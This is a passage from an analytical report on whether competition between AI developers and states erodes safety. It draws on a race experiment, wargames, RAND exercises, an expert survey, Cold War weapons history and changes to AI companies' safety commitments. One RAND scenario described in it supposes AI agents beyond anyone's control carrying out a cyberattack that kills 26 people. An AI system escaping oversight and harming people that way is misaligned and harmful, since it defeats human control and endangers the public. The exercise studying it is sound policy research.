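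At the end of the race, only the winner (or both players, if they tied) risked a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player's actual risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe.

Suppose the maximum chance of a setback is 60%, and that in the first round player A chooses Unsafe and player B chooses Safe. A earns 2.4 points and moves 1.5 steps, while B earns 0.6 points and moves one step. Both see this before they choose again. If both then choose Safe until the race ends after round five, A wins by half a step and has 106.4 points, or about £2.13. A chose Unsafe in one of the five rounds, so the chance of a setback is 12%, and A's expected score is about 94 points. B gets 4.6 points, or about nine pence. If A had also chosen Safe in the first round,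 they would have tied with 55 points each.

So a single reckless move is enough to beat a rival who is always careful. But if both players are always reckless, they still tie and face the maximum risk. The table below compares the expected earnings in a race of average length with what people did from the second round onwards.

| Maximum risk of a setback | Expected points each, both always Safe | Expected points each, both always Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
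|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56% |

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but players were not. Players' taste for risk, measured by their choice among six gambles, did not predict who would choose Unsafe.

The 10% group, which was added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two groups. But 69% of that group were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group, so the groups differed in more than the risk they faced. In an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other traits, the difference was not statistically significant.

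These results fit poorly with Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which competitors slow down when the danger to them is great enough. One possible reason is that players stood to lose only about two pounds. Governments might take a large danger more seriously, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

### Copying a rival and falling behind

Players did respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han estimate that the odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For example, someone who chose Unsafe half the time after a Safe move by the rival would choose it about 70% of the time after an Unsafe one. The analysis they had planned in advance allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the effect was less than half as large and just short of statistical significance. Part of the apparent copying may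 therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless anyway.

Some copying is still plausible, because people in many repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments also reciprocate. It also matches the models in which restraint survives because each side can respond to the other's restraint. Governments may behave similarly when they can see what a rival is doing. But the players saw every move immediately, along with the rival's accumulated risk, whereas a government may learn years later, or never, that a rival skipped a safety test.

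The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were behind chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but Fernández Domingos and Han show this only in a graph, without giving percentages. In their fullest analysis, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but only when both players had just chosen Safe, and the effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). When they left out each player's first-round choice, it was not significant (*p* = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe choice, a longer lead was estimated to make another Unsafe choice slightly more likely.

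The rules also make this result hard to interpret. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the player who was behind had always been the more careful one. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, a team can lead because it is more capable.

Choosing Unsafe from behind was also not always a gamble. Losers faced no risk of a setback, so a player with no hope of winning could choose Unsafe and collect an extra 1.4 points a round without risking anything. If the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always chooses Unsafe, a player who matches the rival can expect about 7 points. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on stays half a step behind and can expect almost 17, with no risk of a setback. Some of the Unsafe choices by players who were behind may therefore have been cautious. A state that is behind in AI has no such protection, because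 its accidents can do harm even if it never catches up.

The finding is nevertheless compatible with the model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a desperate laggard may gamble. Fernández Domingos and Han cite older contest experiments that offer the model some support, because people took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took most of the prize. They also cite a 2002 patent-race experiment by the economist D. J. Zizzo as a rare example of a repeated race in the laboratory. But the results of contest experiments vary with the rules, the players' sex and whether the players have won or lost before.

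The experiment has a more basic limitation as a test of the erosion claim. Every player had a rival, so nobody can tell how much of the recklessness came from competition and how much from the extra points. The players also had no regulators or advisers, could not negotiate, and harmed only themselves if something went wrong.

### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing exercises include some of this detail. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) ran 43 games of Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Usually two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Most games had 8 to 12 players and lasted four or five hours.

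The players came from AI companies, think tanks, insurers, university courses and conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. In at least 10 games, most players worked in AI development or AI governance, and in another 15, most were training to do so. About half the games took place in Britain and none in China, so the people playing Chinese leaders were mostly Europeans and Americans.

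In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty or hacking a rival, and decides what AI research to fund. It can keep its actions and its research secret. A facilitator decides the results, often by rolling dice. The most advanced AI in the game would transform society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll determines whether it is safe.

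Players who ran companies told governments how important safety was, but often neglected it themselves. As the most advanced AI came within reach, they rushed to fill gaps in their safety research or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the AI a chance to wait. No team delayed because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players knew the dangers well.

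Teams rarely agreed to slow down or to develop the AI jointly. When they did, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research programme cheated. Games went better when players paused earlier, before anyone reached the most advanced AI, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues call such caution "perhaps less realistic".

Both commercial and geopolitical pressure appeared in the games. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments also competed by funding, buying from or partnering with their companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players usually portrayed the companies as less responsible than either government, and the Chinese government as at least as careful as the American one. This suggests that commercial pressure explains much of the neglect of safety in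 the games.

Rivalry between states did its clearest damage when the bloc that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its AI, which happened in quite a few games. Some of these attacks, launched because the losing side feared living under its rival's values for good, ruined strong safety efforts. Katzke and Futerman predict such attacks, while Rendall and colleagues doubt that real leaders would take superintelligence seriously enough to launch one. The games can't settle this disagreement, because the players knew from the rules that the AI would be decisive.

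Players also found ways around limits on who could use AI. Teams stole AI models or research secrets in all the games. American officials often wanted autonomous weapons that companies were reluctant to build, and in quite a few games the companies agreed in exchange for money or favourable policy, though some refused. The American government very rarely used its legal power to take over a company's operations. These games give some support to the use claim, that states will use advanced AI whatever its safeguards, but governments more often bargained with companies than overrode them.

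### How the design shaped the games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues designed Intelligence Rising partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and several of its typical outcomes follow from the rules. They built the game so that companies race ahead and cause problems unless governments act early, which partly explains the finding that governments react too slowly. They also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, though they now think the real pace has been closer to the game's than to their forecasts. Facilitators made it harder for the American government to nationalise companies than for the Chinese government, and the Chinese government then appeared better at coordinating companies.

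Players were probably also more reckless because they knew that the game would soon end and that they wouldn't live with the consequences. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a known last round removes the main reason to cooperate, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Fernández Domingos and Han avoided this problem by ending their races at random, but a role-playing game has to finish by a set time. Real leaders may also think that there will be no next round after superintelligence, in which case the games are a better guide to their behaviour.

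The three facilitators who designed and refereed the games also supplied the evidence. Written reports existed for only 17 of the 43 games, and the facilitators grouped their recollections into themes during a discussion. Statements such as "in quite a few games" are therefore impressions rather than counts. The claim that no team delayed deployment is more reliable, since a facilitator would probably remember an exception.

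### RAND's crisis exercises

RAND has run shorter exercises with people closer to power. Each takes two hours and has 10 to 16 participants, who advise the US president on a crisis set at most two years in the future. In *Two Moonshots*, American intelligence reports that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help.

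*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. Participants who thought that arriving first would bring a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would have bypassed the government's usual procedures.

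As in the race models, the choice depended on beliefs about the danger and the value of winning, and news of a Chinese programme did not lead everyone to favour speed. Participants who wanted to speed up often proposed investment, looser energy rules and giving AI companies access to secret government data. These measures do not require companies to cut safety tests, but faster development could still leave less time for safety research, as in Gan's model.

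Participants in another exercise could even see China as a partner. In the scenario, a cyberattack kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and a week later the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) reports on four runs of the exercise with 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. If China was behind the attack, participants considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response. If the AI had acted alone, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to stop it from spreading. They considered these responses incompatible, so a mistake about who was responsible could lead to conflict with China over a danger both countries faced.

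Officials in these exercises know how their departments work, so their decisions are better evidence about governments than those of volunteers playing for two pounds. But nobody plays China, so the exercises can't show how it would respond to an American offer or threat. Participants also respond to options prepared by the organisers, and a facilitator playing the national security adviser leads the discussion. Smith and colleagues changed their scenario and its options slightly between runs.

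Cooperation may also fail because it takes too long. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants in these RAND exercises needed international help to manage the crisis, but negotiations were too slow. Governments also depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. A state in that position might struggle to reassure a rival even if it wanted to.

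RAND could test the erosion claim more directly by running *Two Moonshots* with and without the Chinese programme and randomly assigning participants to the two versions. If those who heard about the programme proposed weaker safety rules, the rivalry would be the likely cause. The larger exercises show that enough people are willing to take part. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs of a scenario about a virus designed with AI, with 119 participants in total.

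### What experts think of the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The survey covered 24 risks for the five years ahead, and each expert rated only the risks they knew about.

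One of these risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as AI developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and use AI for strategic or economic advantage, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. The experts gave it an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. The table below gives their average estimates of the chance that each would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

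| Risk | If governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks | If they take practical, cost-effective measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competition has the lowest figure in both columns and falls by the largest proportion. That could mean that the experts consider it easier to reduce than the other two, though Saeri and colleagues caution that their design can't establish this. The second column assumes that governments and companies will take sensible measures. A race might stop them from doing so, and we can't infer from the 7% how likely such measures are while the race continues.

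The survey does not separate geopolitical from commercial pressure, because its definition covers both. An expert who worries only about competition between OpenAI and Google could give the same rating as one who worries only about China. The experts who responded may also be more worried than most of their peers, since only 20% of those whom Saeri and colleagues approached directly or through other participants completed the survey. Specialists also tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than people with a record of accurate forecasting do.

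The survey, the role-playing games and the race experiment are not fully independent. Alexander Saeri led both the survey and the discussion in which the Intelligence Rising facilitators compared their memories, and The Anh Han, who co-wrote the race experiment, is among the survey's many co-authors. Agreement between the three therefore supports the erosion claim less than agreement between unconnected groups would.

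Saeri and colleagues asked how dangerous competition is, but not whether a country should slow down if its rival does not. Asking only whether AI is moving too fast doesn't settle this either, because a voter may want everyone to slow down but oppose doing so alone. In a useful poll, the same people would say what their country should do if China slowed down and if it did not. Those who would slow down only if China did have the preferences of players in a stag hunt, and a verified agreement could persuade them to slow down. Verification alone would not change the minds of those who would race in both cases, because they have the preferences of players in a prisoner's dilemma.

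## What states did with earlier dangerous technologies

Volunteers playing for two pounds have little to lose, whereas American and Soviet officials during the Cold War made decisions about plutonium, spacecraft and biological weapons that endangered many people. Historians have since obtained some of the papers behind those decisions and interviewed some of the people involved. Several of the cases below bear on the erosion claim, because haste or secrecy may have led a government to neglect safety. The Soviet biological weapons programme bears on the use claim, because the government pressed on with a technology it had promised to give up. In two other cases, governments held back despite the rivalry.

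### Plutonium at Hanford and Mayak

The United States made plutonium for its bombs at Hanford, in Washington State. Fuel fresh from a reactor contains iodine-131, which is radioactive and collects in the thyroid gland. Half of it decays every eight days, so workers let the fuel cool before dissolving it to extract the plutonium. By 1949 they commonly waited 90 to 100 days, which left less than a two-thousandth of the iodine. In early December 1949, they dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days and still had about a quarter of its iodine. ACHRE, a US advisory committee on government radiation experiments, describes the episode, which officials kept secret until 1986.

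This "Green Run" was deliberate. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, and according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*, American officials wanted a way to monitor Soviet plutonium production. If Soviet plants were processing fuel early, aircraft might detect the gases, so the Air Force needed a radioactive plume to test its instruments on. The technology site Gizmodo puts the release at 7,000 to 12,000 curies of iodine-131, two to three times what the planners intended, and quotes a Hanford employee who said staff had not wanted to go ahead in that night's weather. Iodine settled on vegetation from northern Washington to southern Oregon.

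Rivalry was the motive, since the experiment served only to improve American spying. But nobody shortened the cooling time to make plutonium faster. The usual wait was still about three months, even though Hanford's output had risen sharply since the start of the Cold War. Secrecy also removed a check on the planners, because people downwind could not object to a release they did not know about.

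The Soviet Union rushed production at Mayak, its plutonium plant in the Urals. The plant dates from 1946 and had supplied the first Soviet bomb by 1949. According to the Environment & Society Portal, a website on environmental history, Moscow then demanded more bombs in less time, and 17,245 workers received radiation overdoses between 1948 and 1958 because managers disregarded basic safety standards. The plant also dumped liquid waste in the Techa river. *Mayak*, an article in the left-wing Australian newspaper Green Left, dates the decision to do so to July 1947, when only the United States had the bomb, and says that nobody told the people living downstream until the river was heavily contaminated.

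A report for the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the US Defense Department, describes poor construction and the use of prisoners even for highly technical work. The authorities eventually evacuated about 20 villages along the Techa River. *Chelyabinsk nuclear waste explosion* (Clarkin, 2024) reports that a waste tank exploded on 29 September 1957 and exposed 270,000 people to high levels of radiation.

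Mayak is the clearest case here of a race weakening safety. The Soviet Union was behind and took great risks to catch up, as Stafford and colleagues' model allows. In that model, however, a disaster also harms the state that takes the risk, whereas at Mayak the harm fell mostly on workers, prisoners and villagers who had no say in the decision. The race doesn't fully explain what happened at the plant, since the Soviet state also used prison labour in ordinary industries. Hanford never led to evacuations on this scale, but the two countries differed in their politics as well as in who was ahead, and it is impossible to tell from this comparison which difference mattered more.

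### Apollo 1 and Soyuz 1

On 27 January 1967, the American astronauts Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died when fire broke out in their Apollo spacecraft during a ground test. According to BTW Media's summary of the official review, technicians had filled the cabin with pure oxygen at about 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above normal air pressure. The review board never established exactly what started the fire, but it listed six conditions that led to the disaster: the sealed, oxygen-filled cabin, large amounts of combustible material, vulnerable wiring, vulnerable coolant pipes, inadequate means of escape and inadequate arrangements for rescue.

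Engineers had published warnings. *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of a NASA history, describes an earlier research review that found that even supposedly flameproof materials would burn in the cabin's oxygen. In 1964 Frank Hendel, a scientist at the company that built the spacecraft, wrote that pure oxygen was a fire hazard even at five pounds per square inch, less than a third of the pressure in the fatal test.

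The journalist Eric Bergaust later accused NASA of putting speed above safety while denying that it was in a race, but *Chariots for Apollo*, another NASA history, says that "meeting schedules was not the whole story". A congressional committee, whose findings NASA has republished, blamed "overconfidence and complacency" after years of successful tests and flights with pure oxygen. NASA has an interest in this explanation, but the committee was not excusing the agency.

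The race was still part of the background, because the United States would not have tried to reach the Moon by 1970 without competition from the Soviet Union. But neither the board's six conditions nor the committee's explanation includes a decision to reject a precaution for lack of time. NASA also lost crews in 1986 and 2003, when it was not racing anyone to the Moon, so its management failures did not depend on a foreign rival.

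The Soviet managers of Soyuz 1 had more direct warnings. All three uncrewed test flights of the new spacecraft had been flawed, and the last would have killed anyone on board, according to RussianSpaceWeb. The managers still launched cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov on 23 April 1967. His parachute system failed, and he died on landing.

The Space Review, an online magazine, names three broader causes: pressure to fly in time for several anniversaries that year, the need to reassert Soviet dominance after a lull, and the programme's management culture. Only the second directly concerns the United States. The evidence on motive is weaker than the evidence on the spacecraft. RussianSpaceWeb reports only that political pressure for a "space spectacular" is "widely believed".

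The timing makes the race a less complete explanation. Air & Space's *The First Fatal Spaceflight* notes that the Americans were still reeling from the Apollo fire three months earlier. With its rival grounded, the Soviet Union had a good opportunity to fly another uncrewed test. Its managers may instead have seen a chance to retake the lead, or they may have worried about the anniversaries, whose dates were fixed. Competition probably contributed to Komarov's death, but it is a weaker explanation for the Apollo fire.

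### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme and keep only defensive research, although the Soviet Union had promised nothing in return. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years, including more than 200 pounds of anthrax.

The decision is unusually well documented. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programme, according to Wampler's *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (2001). The Vietnam War had sharpened that criticism. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson gave Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, studies arguing that the weapons were very risky and of limited military use. Nixon's science adviser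 recommended destroying the stockpile, and Nixon wanted to appear as a peacemaker. The U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a list of the internal papers, includes a warning from the ambassador to the United Nations that his delegation would be in difficulty if American policy remained unsettled.

The claim that biological weapons had "limited military use" needs some qualification. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* reports that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a large scale. It suggests that defence planners feared poorer countries would acquire them as a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States already had nuclear weapons, so a cheap way to kill many people was worth more to its weaker enemies than to itself. Nixon's decision is good evidence that a state can restrain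 itself without a treaty, but because he gave up little, it is poor evidence that a state would do so with a technology it considered decisive.

Not everyone in Nixon's government obeyed his order to destroy the country's biological weapons. A congressional investigation revealed in 1975 that the CIA had kept a small stock of biological agents, including 100 grams of anthrax.

### The Soviet programme after the ban

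Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons, and the Soviet Union dropped its opposition in 1971. The United States and the Soviet Union then removed the British draft's ban on research and its system of on-site inspection. They signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

At the end of 1971, as the treaty neared completion, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Some of these facilities belonged to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Seven or eight reserve plants could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. By 1990 the programme had tested 13 agents with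 delivery systems. Soviet bombers could have carried the weapons to Europe or China, but not to the mainland United States outside Alaska.

The reasons for the expansion are harder to establish because the official papers remain secret. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) relies heavily on interviews with scientists who lacked the clearance to know how leaders made the decision. One scientist recalled that Soviet commanders considered closing the older programme in the late 1960s because it had produced so little. Many senior officers also thought that nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Similar doubts helped end the American programme, but the Soviet Union expanded its own, so a low opinion of the weapons did not guarantee restraint.

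Zilinskas attributes the difference largely to two men. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind, partly because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics. He apparently saw military money as the quickest way to catch up. He reportedly said that the party would never pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support", though the quotation may be apocryphal. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the military programme, wanted to preserve it. Both could argue that the Americans would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. Fear of a rival therefore helped people who also wanted funding, much as American companies can cite China when they want lighter rules.

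Soviet officials held differing beliefs about the United States. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the programme that American weapons research was continuing. Some of the scientists considered this crude propaganda, and Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known it was false. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that his visit had been superficial.

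After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that a secret American weapons programme continued. They stopped by mid-1971, shortly before the Soviet expansion. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, think the deception may have led to a huge increase in Soviet anthrax production. But Leitenberg later concluded from his interviews that it did not affect the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. Both views could be true if the deception influenced which weapons the Soviet programme made.

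Wampler suggests that revelations such as the CIA's secret stock were also an important motive. That stock became public more than three years after the Soviet leadership approved the expansion, so the disclosure can only have strengthened an existing suspicion. China was also a rival. Soviet and Chinese forces had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the scientists Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed thought China was the intended target.

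The programme also outlasted much of the hostility that had helped to justify it. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed Mikhail Gorbachev's government as many as fifteen times to close it. Leitenberg writes that Politburo papers prove Gorbachev knew of the programme, but Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed. Military officials had their own interest in keeping it and often lied to him about it.

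The Soviet case is the best historical support here for the use claim, because a government violated a ban it had signed, for its own purposes and over many years. But the ban was a promise without inspections, whereas some AI safeguards physically limit what a user can do. The support is also limited because the Soviet Union made and stored the weapons but, as far as historians know, did not use them in war after the treaty.

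### How an anthrax leak stayed in dispute

In April and May 1979, an outbreak of anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Officials blamed contaminated meat. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) showed that the anthrax had come from Compound 19, a military biological facility in the city.

Investigators visited Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993, interviewed survivors and victims' families, and worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the daytime in the first week of April 1979. Sixty of them fell within a strip about four kilometres long, running south from Compound 19. Livestock had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Several victims had attended classes at a neighbouring army base that began on Monday 2 April, and the first person fell ill on 4 April. From 2 to 4 April,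 the wind blew along the line only on the Monday. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reports that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in a vent at the anthrax plant.

American intelligence agencies had suspected something similar by 1980, but proof was much harder to get. The Soviet Union closed the city to foreigners, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Meselson himself called the official story "completely plausible" in 1988. Even proof of a leak would not have settled the matter, because the treaty allowed defensive research, and officials at the facility later said they had been working on a vaccine. Meselson thought the leak might have been less than a gram, while American analysts argued that it must have been pounds.

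The programme was also so secret that few people within the Soviet armed forces knew about it. Outsiders learned its scale mainly from people who had worked in it, beginning with Vladimir Pasechnik, a laboratory director who defected in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992. A right to inspect might have let other countries confirm their suspicions years earlier, though inspectors would still have had to distinguish weapons work from vaccine research.

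### The test ban of 1963

Nuclear tests in the air are hard to hide because the wind carries radioactive debris across borders. That helped the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agree on the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which they signed on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, but allowed them underground.

Negotiations for the Limited Test Ban Treaty took more than eight years. In 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union informally stopped testing nuclear weapons. According to *Limited Test Ban Treaty*, a short history, the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States followed two weeks later. That October the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. The pause had depended on each side expecting the other to continue it, much as pacing does in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

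Public pressure helped revive the talks. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* says the discovery of radioactive deposits in American wheat and milk in 1959 led more people to oppose testing. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave leaders another reason to act. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says President John F. Kennedy then stepped up his efforts for a test ban because it would make it harder for more countries to develop powerful nuclear weapons.

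Inspection had long been an obstacle to a test ban. The Soviet Union would accept only a ban without verification, while the United States and Britain insisted on intrusive verification, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. Underground explosions were the main difficulty, because from far away they can look like small earthquakes. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished it less than a month after meeting in Moscow.

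The treaty reduced fallout, but it did not stop the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, concludes that it even helped the superpowers develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Some of those tests leaked radiation. In December 1970, the American test Baneberry sent a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air. The National Security Archive's *The Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2013) describes a "gentlemen's agreement" between the American and Soviet governments not to criticise each other publicly over possible breaches.

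The rivals therefore cooperated on safety while they continued to compete. This counts against the strong version of the erosion claim, that rivalry always makes governments less careful. But the treaty removed a visible danger to their own citizens and required little military sacrifice. An agreement to slow weapons development would have been a harder test of whether rivals can cooperate on safety.

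States later made agreements with independent inspection, but mostly when rivalry was weaker. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 new such agreements in the 1990s, just after the Cold War, and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear history has become a common source of advice about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons from it. Several features of the older cases have close parallels in AI. AI companies keep their most capable models secret for a time, so a government may overestimate what a rival has, as some Soviet officials did. AI is also dual-use. It can find software flaws for defenders or attackers, just as genetic engineering could produce a drug or a resistant strain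 of plague. Ovchinnikov exploited a fear of being second that also appears in American arguments about China.

Frontier AI differs from these earlier technologies in who develops it. Governments ran or commissioned the work at Hanford, Mayak, NASA and Biopreparat, so the institutions under pressure from the rivalry also controlled safety. Private companies build most frontier models, and they can refuse a government's request, which Mayak's managers could hardly do. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) adds that AI development is spread over tens of firms and countries. It considers this difference more important than any similarity, and recommends working on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to tightly restrict the technology.

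AI models are also much easier to copy than nuclear weapons. A country that stole a bomb design still needed a plant like Mayak to make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough computing power to run it. A state could therefore obtain a frontier model without years of rushed work in its own laboratories, which makes the use claim more worrying for AI than it was for plutonium.

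A ban like Nixon's would be much more disruptive for AI, because companies and public services depend on AI and no business depended on anthrax bombs. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control for AI, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability that governments can't count and cap like a class of weapons. This is a strong objection to copying missile treaties, but a weaker one to limiting particular uses of AI, because the test ban also left most nuclear activities alone.

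Nuclear technology, like AI today, had no obvious line between peaceful and dangerous uses. RWTH Aachen University's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that states negotiated one, and that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where it lay. The bargain that gave most countries civilian nuclear technology in exchange for forgoing the bomb depended on such a line. Governments may still be able to agree on one for AI, but they would have to do so for a technology that changes much faster.

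The choice of historical cases can mislead as well. A search for disasters or restraint during a rivalry will find examples of either, such as Mayak and the test ban, but it can't establish how often rivalry leads to each. For that, researchers would need to choose technologies without regard to how they turned out, and include hurried projects that had no accidents as well as accidents in projects without a rival. *AI and Arms Control* partly does this by examining both failed and successful attempts to restrict weapons. States have largely respected the ban on permanently blinding lasers, for example, but attempts to limit submarine warfare and the bombing of cities collapsed in wartime.

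Even a fair selection of cases would depend on which secrets have come out. Historians know about the Soviet biological programme largely because scientists defected and the Soviet Union collapsed. A state that still hides a similar programme may appear to have kept its promise. Caution can also go unnoticed, because an official who delays a dangerous launch leaves no accident to investigate.

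## How AI companies have rewritten their safety commitments

Since 2024, AI companies have loosened several of their safety commitments, and they have cited other developers more often than other countries as the reason. Unlike the Green Run and the Soviet weapons programme, which governments kept secret for years, these commitments are public. Some companies also keep the old versions online, so anyone can compare the wording and the reasons given for each change.

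### The promises made in Seoul

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it tests for severe risks, and to define the thresholds at which those risks become intolerable. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, they also promised not to develop or deploy models that exceeded those thresholds. The British government's page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows that more organisations had joined by February 2025.

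The promise had no exception for a company whose rivals went ahead. But each company set its own thresholds, and nobody could enforce the thresholds. Tech Monitor quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the agreement but said it would need "other regulatory measures" beside it. At an earlier summit, four leading developers had agreed to let governments test their models before release, but Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access by late April 2024.

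### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels, sets of protections that grew stricter as models became more capable. If the models improved faster than the protections, Anthropic would pause training or delay release until the protections caught up. The 2024 and 2025 versions of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* both describe a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

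The commitment always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under a footnote in the 2024 version, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger.

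Anthropic also loosened several detailed requirements. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying that the shorter deadline had led to rushed tests. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third level of security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users getting around the model's safeguards, which doesn't require theft. The argument is plausible, but the change also made the standard easier to meet in the same month that Anthropic first put it into effect.

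Anthropic went much further in February 2026, when it rewrote its policy to separate the steps it would take regardless of its competitors from those it thought the whole industry should take. The most demanding protections became recommendations for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company still promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

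In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove that they were dangerous.
- The political climate had turned against regulation and towards "AI competitiveness and economic growth".
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that found it "currently not possible" to secure a model against the most capable state hackers.

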